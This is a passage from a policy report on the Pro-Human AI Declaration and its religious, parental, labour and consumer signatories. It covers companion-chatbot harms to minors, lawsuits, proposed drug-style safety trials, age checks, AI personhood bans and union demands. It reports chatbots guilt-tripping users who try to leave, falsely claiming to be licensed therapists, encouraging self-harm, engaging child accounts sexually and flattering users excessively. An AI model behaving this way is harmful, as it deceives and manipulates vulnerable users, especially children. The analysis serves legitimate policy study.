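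The Vatican applied the idea to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of January 2025. The note says that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person, and warns that children who grow up with humanlike chatbots might come to treat other people as services. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed in May 2026. Aleteia (2026) quotes him as writing that AI systems "do not undergo experiences" and "do not know from within" what love or friendship means. On that view, when a chatbot tells a lonely teenager that it missed her, the claim is false.

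The encyclical appeared almost three months after the declaration, so it cannot explain why Catholics such as Ryan T. Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, signed at the launch, but it gives them a weightier authority to cite. Leo had already warned that "affectionate" chatbots could become "hidden architects of our emotional states", according to Catholic Online's *Pope Leo XIV Warns That Affectionate AI Chatbots Threaten Human Dignity*. *Two Magnificences*, a secular response on a European Commission discussion site, argues that the encyclical strengthens the case for classifying AI companions used mainly by minors as high-risk under EU law.

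Dignity is a broad enough idea for the industry to endorse too, but there is disagreement over what it requires of a company. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed Fondazione Child and Child Dignity Alliance's *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at the Vatican.

### Toscano, Moore, Kim and the parents

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wants to protect the family's reasons to exist. In *A Future for the Family*, Toscano, Morell and colleagues (2025) warn that technology could make the family "functionally and biologically unnecessary". Products can now do work that households once did, such as teaching children, nursing the sick and keeping people company. Toscano wants technology that returns this work to the household. In Hardin's release, Toscano accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist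 project" to replace the person and the family.

Anderson was among the 28 signers of that earlier agenda, according to Catholic World Report's *Catholics back new pro-family agenda on technology and human flourishing*. Clare Morell, who co-wrote the agenda, also signed the declaration. The word "biologically" suggests a concern with reproductive technology. The declaration never mentions that subject, and progressives would probably have refused to sign it if it had.

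Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders is friendlier to the industry. In May 2025, he and other Christian leaders wrote to President Trump in *Christianity in the Age of AI* that America "must win" the AI race, though not at any cost. They wanted tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Moore therefore wants America to win the race for useful tools without anyone racing to build superintelligence. This position is coherent but hard to enforce, because the same companies pursue both with the same models.

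Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, mainly worries that ethics is falling behind. In October 2025 he and Moore joined Jewish leaders in Rome to sign a statement that AI must stay under human control, as reported in Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The event's host, the American Security Foundation, later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) argues that a "pro-human worldview" will not emerge by itself and that religious communities must supply it.

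The bereaved parents who signed argue from experience. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. She told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that the company had designed its chatbots to blur the line between human and machine, and that the chatbot had never told her son to get help from a person. Other signatories, including Julianna Arnold and Maurine Molak, lost children who had been harmed on social media. They had spent years asking for rules on those platforms, and see chatbots as the same mistake repeated.

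### What the third theme would change

Under Defense of Family and Community Bonds, the broadest of the seven principles, AI "should not supplant" family, friends, congregations and local ties. If a widower chats to an app in the evening and still sees his grandchildren, the app hasn't replaced anyone. If millions of people gradually stopped calling each other, that would be a loss, but no single company would have caused it. A law could more easily stop companies from advertising a product as a substitute for friends than prevent such a gradual change.

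Child Protection is narrower. It forbids companies from exploiting children or undermining their wellbeing through AI that creates emotional attachment or leverage. A company could offer an AI reading tutor that a child grows fond of, but it could not make the tutor plead with the child to buy a subscription.

The Right to Grow covers harm that comes from what a child misses out on. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family (with Michael Toscano)*, Toscano argues that a chatbot's "infinite patience" can hold children back. Friends get bored, disagree and walk away, which teaches children to wait, compromise and apologise. The argument is plausible, but it would take years of observation to show that a particular product had stunted a particular child.

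The Bot-or-Not Labeling principle covers articles, images and other content, while No Deceptive Identity covers conversations. Under No Deceptive Identity, a chatbot should say that it is artificial and "not a professional". Garcia alleged that a chatbot had presented itself to her son as a licensed psychotherapist. The rule fits awkwardly with the principle on AI Loyalty, because a therapy chatbot would have to deny being a therapist while meeting all of a therapist's duties. Disclosure may achieve little on its own. Character.AI already displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, and users still became attached to them.

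The "No Behavioral Addiction" provision addresses that attachment by ruling out compulsive use caused by manipulation or flattery. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that the apps answered about two-fifths of them with such manipulation, including guilt, appeals to curiosity and other pressure to stay. In experiments with 3,300 adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A regulator could test for this behaviour and ban it without first defining addiction.

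### Evidence on companion chatbots and young people

Many teenagers have tried AI companions, but far fewer seem to rely on them. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had discussed a serious matter with a companion instead of a person. The Pew Research Center asked teenagers a more specific question in a survey published in February 2026, and found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

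Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. About 13% had asked AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those thought the advice had helped. The survey did not measure whether the advice was good.

In 2025 ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, which signed the declaration, had adults pose as children and talk to Character.AI chatbots for 50 hours through accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. Many were sexual. Both groups campaign against such products. Their test shows how the chatbots behaved with a child's account, but not how often ordinary children had the same experience.

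Most evidence of cause and effect comes from studies of adults. Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning the voice and the topic. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. In separate experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger.

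These studies support rules against specific conduct, such as sexual conversations with children or pressure not to log off, but they do not show that companions make the average teenager more suicidal. Even if the average effect is small, a few vulnerable users could still suffer severe harm, which is what the parents describe.

### The lawsuits

By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app developer's compilation of court records.

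Garcia's suit of October 2024 advanced furthest in court. She sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not a product under product liability law. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas it expressed.

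This distinction is important to the third theme because a law against manipulative design could survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a law against what a chatbot says. But the two are hard to separate, because a chatbot's flattery is both a design choice and something the chatbot says. The free-speech group FIRE argued in Garcia's case that chatbot output is protected. No higher court resolved the question, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Garcia and three other families formally ended their cases in October, on undisclosed terms.

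Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. The declaration calls for time limits on lawsuits to allow for harms that emerge slowly, but a family that sues ten years later may find no company left to pay. This is a strong argument for testing products before release as well as suing afterwards.

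OpenAI now faces the larger number of lawsuits. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it in August 2025 over his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Tech Justice Law (2026), which also signed the declaration, announced three more suits in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida had sued in June, and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

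Many of the states' claims resemble those they had brought against Meta. In August, during a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The states can therefore win large sums by claiming that a product's design is addictive, even without a final verdict in their favor.

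### Could regulators test chatbots like drugs?

The declaration calls on developers to test chatbots "like drugs" for increased suicidal ideation, which means thinking about or planning suicide. In a drug-style trial, researchers would recruit several thousand teenagers with their parents' consent and give a random half of them the chatbot. They would interview both groups every week or two using a standard scale, such as the Columbia scale used in drug trials, and compare how many in each group developed suicidal thoughts.

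Antidepressants show how large the trial would need to be. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on the drugs showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, against 2% on placebo, and none died by suicide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

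n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would require about 1,140 teenagers per group, and detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% would require almost 13,800. The smaller effect would still matter, because half a percentage point among ten million users is 50,000 young people.

Recruiting the right teenagers would be difficult. Those already at risk are the most important to study, but an ethics committee would hesitate to give them a product that researchers suspect is harmful. Drug trials can justify some risk because the patients might get better. A comparison group would also be hard to maintain, since most teenagers have already used an AI companion and could open a different one at home. Trials are still possible. In 2025, a Dartmouth team published a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 adults, in which staff monitored the conversations,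 and reported a large drop in symptoms of depression.

The biggest difference from drugs is that developers alter a chatbot's model or instructions every few weeks, while a pill's chemistry stays the same for decades. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. An eight-week trial of the previous version would have missed the problem. Changes to the chatbot also affect the evidence in Kentucky's suit against Character.AI. The suit describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm, but Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safety measures.

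Developers could run automated tests on every update. McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and found that they handled the most and least dangerous questions well but were inconsistent on those in between. Such tests can be run in hours, but they measure the chatbot's answers, not the user's state of mind. Short tests can also miss failures in long conversations, where OpenAI has admitted its safeguards may weaken.

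Medical devices are a better model than drugs for regulating chatbots. The FDA already lets makers of AI devices agree with it in advance on which software changes they can make without a new application. A similar rule for chatbots could require automated tests for each update, a human trial for a new companion product or a major change in how it forms relationships, and reports of serious incidents after release. Florida's agencies have begun working with FLI on a form for such reports.

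### Age checks

A company needs some idea of which users are children before it can give them special protection. The declaration does not mention age checks, but Child Protection and the Right to Grow would put heavy pressure on companies to adopt them. To identify children, a company has to check adults as well, by asking for identity documents, scanning faces or guessing ages from behaviour.

Privacy groups object that checking age with identity documents creates new records of who said what to a chatbot. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained the identity photographs of about 70,000 users, collected largely to settle disputes about users' ages. Estimating age from behaviour avoids the need for documents, but the company has to analyse private conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the declaration's principle on psychological privacy. Either method can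 wrongly shut out adults, including those without identity papers.

The free-speech objection to age checks is that people will not ask about abuse, sexuality or illness if they must identify themselves first. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in June 2025, reasoning that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them. But most of what a chatbot produces is lawful for minors, and in 2011 the Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children. A general age check for chatbots would therefore be harder to defend in court than one for sexual roleplay. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by banning chatbots from falsely claiming to be human to users of any age and from manipulating them when they say goodbye.

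### The ban on AI personhood

"No AI Personhood" denies AI systems legal status and tells developers not to design systems that would "deserve personhood".

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 had already enacted something like the first half, in laws that deny personhood to AI and also to animals or features of the landscape. A 2025 Ohio bill would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient" and barring them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

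The practical argument for these laws is that companies could use AI persons to avoid liability. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering "electronic persons" that would pay for damage they caused, and more than 150 experts objected, partly for this reason. Religious signers add that personhood for machines would diminish human personhood. This argument is weaker than the one about liability, because companies already have legal personhood and no one thinks they are human.

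On the other side, the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an advanced AI system with rights to hold property and make contracts would have something to lose from conflict with people, and so a reason to cooperate, whether or not it had feelings. This could work only if the system cared about keeping its property and courts could enforce its contracts, and it might leave AI systems richer than their makers. Permanent refusal is still a strong commitment to make before anyone knows what such systems will be like.

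The second half has support from people with very different beliefs. If an AI system could suffer, a company could make millions of copies that suffer, and switching them off might be seriously wrong. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has long argued that developers should avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its AI division and has since signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, wrote in 2025 that AI should not even *seem* conscious. His rule is easier to follow, because a developer can stop a chatbot from talking about its feelings, but following it doesn't settle whether the chatbot has any.

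Researchers on AI welfare object that moral status depends on facts that no declaration or law can settle. Ohio's lawmakers, for example, can decide whether a machine may own a house, but not whether it is sentient. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility of conscious or otherwise morally significant AI in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for it. Scientists have lists of possible signs of consciousness, drawn from competing theories, but no agreed test, so a developer cannot know whether it has complied with the second half. It would also have a reason to avoid investigating, or to train its models to deny having any experience.

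The objection is weaker against the first half. Most countries punish cruelty to animals without making animals legal persons, and could protect AI systems in the same way if evidence ever justified it. But the second half should trouble some religious signers too. If Pope Leo is right that AI cannot have experiences, no design could ever deserve personhood, so there is nothing to prohibit.

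## What the unions want that the declaration leaves out

Three labour organisations signed the declaration at its launch: the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Like the religious signers, they appeal to human dignity, but they connect it with work. The Tech Institute attached its own statement listing eight policies, five of which have no counterpart in the declaration.

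### Which AFL-CIO signed

The AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 unions that represent about 15 million workers. The technology institute that its president, Liz Shuler, created in 2021 signed the declaration, but the federation itself did not. FLI initially named the federation as the signer, and Nguyen's article now ends with a correction that calls the institute "a separate entity".

It would be wrong to cite the declaration as the position of the AFL-CIO's 15 million workers. The mistake is understandable, because the institute that signed it shares a name and a programme on AI with the federation. But the institute's signature doesn't commit the federation's member unions, some of which have a strong interest in AI's growth because their members build data centres. The federation set its own policy at its convention in June 2026, and the AI section of its *Resolution 7* (2026) doesn't mention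 the declaration.

### The Tech Institute's statement

In its supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the Tech Institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and affirms the five themes by title, but does not endorse any individual principle.

The institute calls work "an essential element of human dignity". Religious signers hold that people have worth whether or not they are useful. The two ideas are compatible, since someone can have worth without a job and still be badly hurt by losing one. But the institute's view counts against one popular answer to automation, which is to tax AI profits and pay everyone a comfortable income, because people would still lose what the institute thinks they get from working.

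The institute also refuses to "concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable". FLI makes the same argument about superintelligence, but the institute applies it to ordinary products too. A hospital could decide not to buy an AI system at all, and its nurses would help make that decision.

The institute points out that AI has limits and does not replace the hands-on knowledge that many jobs require. FLI mostly fears AI that could do almost any job, while the institute also fears employers who replace people with AI that does the job badly. The argument about AI's limits will get weaker as models improve, but the case for giving workers a say doesn't depend on it.

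The eight policies are the headings of the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the federation published in October, five months before the declaration. They are therefore a standing programme rather than a list of amendments to FLI's text.

| Tech Institute's policy | What the AFL-CIO means by it | Counterpart in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Labour rights and collective bargaining | Employers negotiate over new technology and give notice of job cuts | None |
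| Guardrails against harmful uses at work | Workers consent to data collection and can appeal to a human over pay, discipline or dismissal | Partial: Meaningful Human Control and the two privacy principles, none of which mentions employers |
| Copyright and intellectual property | No training on creative work without consent and payment | None |
| Worker-centred training | Unions and employers run retraining and apprenticeships together | None |
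| Worker voice in research and development | Unions take part in publicly funded AI research | None |
| Transparency and accountability | Workers get clear explanations, and companies pay for harm | Strong: Capability Honesty, Failure Transparency and the liability principles |
| Government procurement | Agencies refuse unsafe systems and negotiate with unions before adopting AI | None |
| Civil rights and democratic integrity | No discrimination by algorithm, and serious consequences for undermining democracy | Partial: Liberty and Bot-or-Not Labeling |

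The declaration never mentions discrimination, although Colorado had already devoted an AI statute to it. Conservative guests at the New Orleans meeting may have resisted the subject, because many on the right see rules against biased AI as progressive politics in disguise. The meeting was confidential, so this is hard to check.

### If an employer replaces its staff

Two principles come closest to the unions' concerns. Shared Prosperity states that people should share AI's benefits "broadly", and Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in "transforming work".

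Suppose an insurer pays 200 claims handlers $80,000 a year each, then buys an AI system that lets 80 of them do the same work. It dismisses the other 120 and saves $9.6 million a year in pay. If the system costs $2.6 million, the insurer is $7 million better off.

The Shared Prosperity principle would not clearly require anything of this insurer. It could spend the $7 million on lower premiums, which would arguably share the benefits broadly, since many customers would each gain a little, even though 120 people would lose their jobs. A union would want some of the money to go to the workforce through severance, retraining, higher pay or a shorter week, but the principle doesn't favour workers over customers or shareholders.

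A bill in Congress, Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, would make the idea more definite. It would tax the AI industry and put the money into an "AI Horizon Fund" for displaced workers, covering job training, paid work that earns a credential, and a stronger safety net. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) includes endorsements from the head of the Teamsters and from the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, who helped draft the declaration. Weingarten called the levy a "Big Tech tax". If that description is right, the AI companies would pay for the 120 workers' retraining, and the insurer might owe nothing.

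The Democratic Authority principle could require much more, depending on whose support counts. If voters' support is enough, the insurer only has to obey the laws they have approved, and one company's redundancies may be too small to count as "transforming work" anyway. If the people affected must give their support, the insurer would need its staff's agreement before replacing them. The principle's rejection of "unilateral corporate" decree fits this second reading, which is close to collective bargaining. But the principle does not mention unions or workplace votes, so an employer could reasonably choose the first.

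German law offers a possible middle course. Employees can elect a works council, and their employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor them. The council can also call in an outside expert when the employer introduces AI, but it cannot simply forbid the employer to cut jobs.

### What SAG-AFTRA won by bargaining

SAG-AFTRA's July 2026 to June 2030 contract with the film and television studios is far more specific than any of the declaration's principles. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the contract's rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of real performers.

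If a studio films an actor and builds a replica of her from the footage, she has the same rights over it as over a replica made from a scan. The studio can alter her performance without asking her again only if the altered version stays within what she performed or recorded, or within a script she had received by the last day she performed the scene. For films that begin shooting from July 2027, the studio will need her consent before the replica speaks her lines in Spanish. During a strike, it cannot use the replica for work that requires her consent and that she could refuse to do in person. If the studio sells the replica, it stays responsible for what the buyer does with it, unless the union accepts the buyer and the buyer accepts the same rules.

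The contract also covers "synthetics", AI-generated characters who look human but are not recognisable as any real performer. A studio that wants to use one in a human role must notify the union and bargain. The studios also stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic this way unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film, beyond what a digital replica could provide. The union expects this to limit such casting to a few cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. A studio might argue that saving money counts as value, and the union could answer that the saving goes to the studio and adds nothing to the film. An arbitrator would decide, and could award more than the wages a human actor would have earned.

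The terms on AI training are much weaker. If a studio licenses its films to an outside company to train a public AI model, it must notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence and any payment. The studio does not need the actors' consent, and the clause does not appear to cover a studio that trains its own model.

Screen Daily reported that members approved the contract with 91.4% of the votes cast. Turnout was 19.3%, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted for it.

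Under the declaration alone, a studio could replace the detective with a synthetic performer as long as it labelled the result. The contract specifies who owes each duty and gives the union a way to enforce it. But union contracts cover few workers, since only about one in ten US employees belongs to a union, and closer to one in seventeen in the private sector. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* therefore recommends bargaining for whole industries at once.

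### Demands on states and Congress in 2026

The AFL-CIO wants new laws as well as contracts. Delegates at its June convention demanded that public and private employers bargain over AI, that every state pass worker-centred AI laws, and that government, employers and technology companies together strengthen the safety net. They also called for government purchasing to favour union-made products and again backed the PRO Act, a long-stalled federal bill that would make it easier to form unions. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief that the Economic Policy Institute published with the Tech Institute on 30 November, also makes the PRO Act a main recommendation.

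The federation's California branch has had the clearest success. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its bill against "robot bosses" in 2025, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. On 30 September 2026 he signed four workplace laws, summarised in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employers may no longer rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. When AI is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer must include information about AI's role in the advance notice state law already requires. The other two laws restrict surveillance that infers emotions and most electronic monitoring in workplace bathrooms.

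These laws would do little for the insurer's 120 workers. The workers would learn that they were dismissed because of AI, but the insurer would not have to keep, retrain or compensate them. The rule on automated dismissals would not apply, because human managers made the decision. California has regulated the use of AI to manage workers much more than its use to replace them.

In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO, its Tech Institute, the AFT and dozens of other groups wrote to Congress asking for a federal law that protects workers nationwide and lets states add stronger protections. The letter appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). FLI signed after the organisers had delivered it. Weingarten, in turn, has since adopted the safety researchers' main concern, saying that warnings about rogue AI agents are "no longer the stuff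 of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The measured losses are still small compared with the forecasts. US employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or less than 5%, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. This number is uncertain. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) says employers appear to be using AI to justify cuts whether or not it can do the work. Other employers may hire fewer people without announcing it.

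Payroll data suggest this second effect is real for young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish records for 11 exposed occupations and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Both studies used data from before the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the next few years.

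Workers' share of the economy has also fallen. The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 that the share is below half. But the share was declining long before ChatGPT, and AI's part in the latest fall is unclear.

Some union members have gained a great deal from data-centre construction. Spending on it reached a record $6.5 billion in July, according to Mills Rodrigo, while other private non-residential construction had been shrinking. One electricians' local in the Washington area has taken on hundreds of apprentices. The building trades' federation announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March, the same month as the declaration. The AFT trains teachers to use AI in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic,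 and Weingarten opposes a national moratorium on data centres. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that several AFL-CIO leaders also opposed a moratorium at the convention. The president of the office workers' union disagrees and has called on labour to unite against the data centres because of the technology they make possible.

### Would these rules slow productivity?

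The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the laws on dismissals and layoff notices because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The broader economic objection is that bargaining and reviews delay useful technology. If AI could raise output per hour by 5% and negotiations delayed it for a year, the country would lose that year's gain, some of which would have gone to workers and customers.

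Shuler replies that workers make the technology better. She told Brady (2026), in *Can unions power the AI economy?*, that companies should "get workers in the lab", and pointed to the federation's partnership with Microsoft, which dates from December 2023. She also cited offshoring, when the country moved production abroad with no plan for the people who lost their jobs. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* makes the related argument, based partly on a case study of Deutsche Telekom, that employers have more reason to invest in AI that complements workers' skills if workers have enough power to block the cheapest form of automation.

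Some evidence supports this. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a German reform that freed some new companies from having to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The companies that still had worker directors invested more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as they received an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. The best agents gained little, even though the assistant had learned from conversations like theirs. A union would want the company to pay for that sort of contribution.

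Shuler's reply works best for tools that people use in their jobs, and is much weaker when the AI does the whole job. The insurer's claims handlers could help to improve the system, but 120 of them would be helping to replace themselves. Better consultation will not remove this trade-off between faster productivity growth and the workers' livelihoods. Advance notice, severance and retraining would cost the insurer some of its $7 million but would not prevent the change, so they seem easier to defend on economic grounds than a veto.

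### Where other signers would disagree

In Hardin's launch release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said AI should work for "the good of the American worker". Conservatives who agree with him may still prefer to help workers through tariffs, tax credits or lower immigration rather than stronger unions. The AFL-CIO supports some tariffs too, but the PRO Act would be a serious obstacle to agreement. It would let unions collect fees from non-members in the roughly two dozen states where "right-to-work" laws forbid this, and Republicans have defended those laws for decades.

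The rest of the federation's programme would be even harder for many conservative signers to accept. The same convention called for a path to citizenship and single-payer health care and denounced mass deportation, according to People's World's *Major resolutions passed by AFL-CIO reflect strong, growing labor movement*. Steve Bannon is one of the best-known supporters of mass deportation, though he has backed higher taxes on the wealthy. Delegates called for those too, along with higher taxes on corporations, according to a summary by the North Shore AFL-CIO.

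Signers from business have a more direct conflict of interest. Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed. An employer could accept all 33 principles without negotiating over AI with its staff. The small-business owners who signed later would mostly lose from purchasing rules that favour unionised suppliers. FLI would probably have lost some of these signatures if the declaration had included a principle on collective bargaining. The supplemental statement let the Tech Institute put the demand on record without asking anyone else to agree to it.

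## Why consumer and progressive groups signed

Consumer and progressive groups share the unions' distrust of large AI companies, but they look to courts and regulators more than to bargaining. They argue that a few firms are turning economic power into political power and using it to escape the law. Three principles in the declaration's second theme and all seven in its fifth address this argument.

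### The argument about corporate power

Ralph Nader has argued this way since 1965, when he accused American carmakers in *Unsafe at Any Speed* of selling dangerously designed cars. In 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer who soon joined the Supreme Court, called Nader perhaps the most effective antagonist of American business in a confidential memo to the US Chamber of Commerce. In *Ralph Nader's Response to the Powell Memorandum of August 23, 1971*, Nader (2025) describes the memo as a blueprint for corporate political power.

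Nader has since applied the argument from his response to Powell to driverless cars, though the response itself is not about AI. *Ralph Nader to Uber* (2026) reports his June 2026 open letter condemning Uber's efforts to limit its liability for crashes. His targets included an amendment to a federal transport bill that, according to consumer advocates, would give ride-hailing companies sweeping immunity for crashes their drivers cause.

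Branch (2025) of Public Citizen, which Nader founded, told a House committee in *From Principles to Policy* that automated systems can turn down thousands of loan applicants in seconds, and that the lender may then claim there is no human decision-maker to confront. Branch also warned that much of the financial system depends on a few companies for chips, cloud computing and AI models, so one supplier's failure could hit many banks at once.

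Progressive Democrats of America tries to move the Democratic Party to the left. Its reasons for signing are less clear than Public Citizen's, because Hardin's launch release quotes nobody from the group.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, is more concerned with what dominant firms choose to build. In remarks republished by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, he wrote that there is "nothing inevitable" about growing concentration in technology. He thinks start-ups tend to build what the largest companies will buy, so a few business models shape the whole industry.

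### Monopolies, bailouts, useful products and lobbying

US antitrust law allows a company to hold a monopoly unless it gained or kept it by unfairly excluding rivals, as a federal judge found in 2024 that Google had done in internet search. The No AI Monopolies principle covers any monopoly that concentrates power and stifles innovation, however the company got it. But several companies sell leading AI models, so the principle might not apply to the present market. The signers' real complaint is about a handful of firms rather than one, and a legislature could act on it by restricting partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

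No Corporate Welfare closely follows Public Citizen's position. Branch asked Congress to rule out a bailout before any crisis, because investors who expect a rescue have a reason to take bigger risks. He pointed to circular financing, in which a technology company invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on the investor's chips or cloud services. These deals can make demand look larger than it is.

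Congress would find it hard to keep a promise not to bail out AI companies if hospitals and banks depended on one that was failing. Regulators already make large banks plan for their own orderly failure, and a similar duty for AI companies would make the promise more believable. The principle also leaves out ordinary subsidies, which are neither bailouts nor exemptions from regulation. Public Citizen attacked the Trump administration's AI plan for giving technology giants "sweetheart deals" such as discounted power for data centres.

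Acemoglu's work gives some content to Genuine Value Creation, which otherwise sounds empty. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year and pays $6 million of it to skilled workers, leaving $4 million for its owners. It then buys an AI system that lets lower-paid workers do the job less well. Revenue falls to $9 million and the cost of labour and software to $4 million, so the owners now get $5 million even though the firm produces less. *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026) calls for redirecting AI away from excessive automation of this sort. Governments could do that more easily through taxes, research grants and purchases for schools and hospitals than by deciding which products have "authentic value".

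The signers also want to stop AI companies from having "undue influence" over the rules that govern them. In *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosures and found that 3,570 of 13,699 lobbyists, or 26%, worked on AI at least once in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings of a lobbyist with a client. The Chamber of Commerce, which had received Powell's memo, hired the most lobbyists.

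These figures count lobbyists but don't measure their influence. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else, and the search also covered data centres and driverless vehicles. The Constitution protects lobbying, so a law against regulatory capture would probably have to rely on disclosure, limits on officials taking jobs at companies they regulated, and better pay for experts in government.

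### How liability works now

An injured person who sues for negligence in the United States has to prove four things:

- the company owed them a duty of care
- it did less than a reasonable company would have done
- this failure caused the injury
- the law compensates that kind of injury

In a product liability case, the injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. They have to show that each is more likely than not. If a bottle explodes because of a manufacturing fault, they don't have to show that the bottler was careless. If the design is at fault, many states require evidence that a safer design was feasible.

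Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that only ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI developers, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* goes too far in treating the question as settled for chatbot apps, because it relies on the ruling in Megan Garcia's case, which does not bind other courts.

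Companies can still be held liable for negligent software design. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. Meta must pay 70% of the award.

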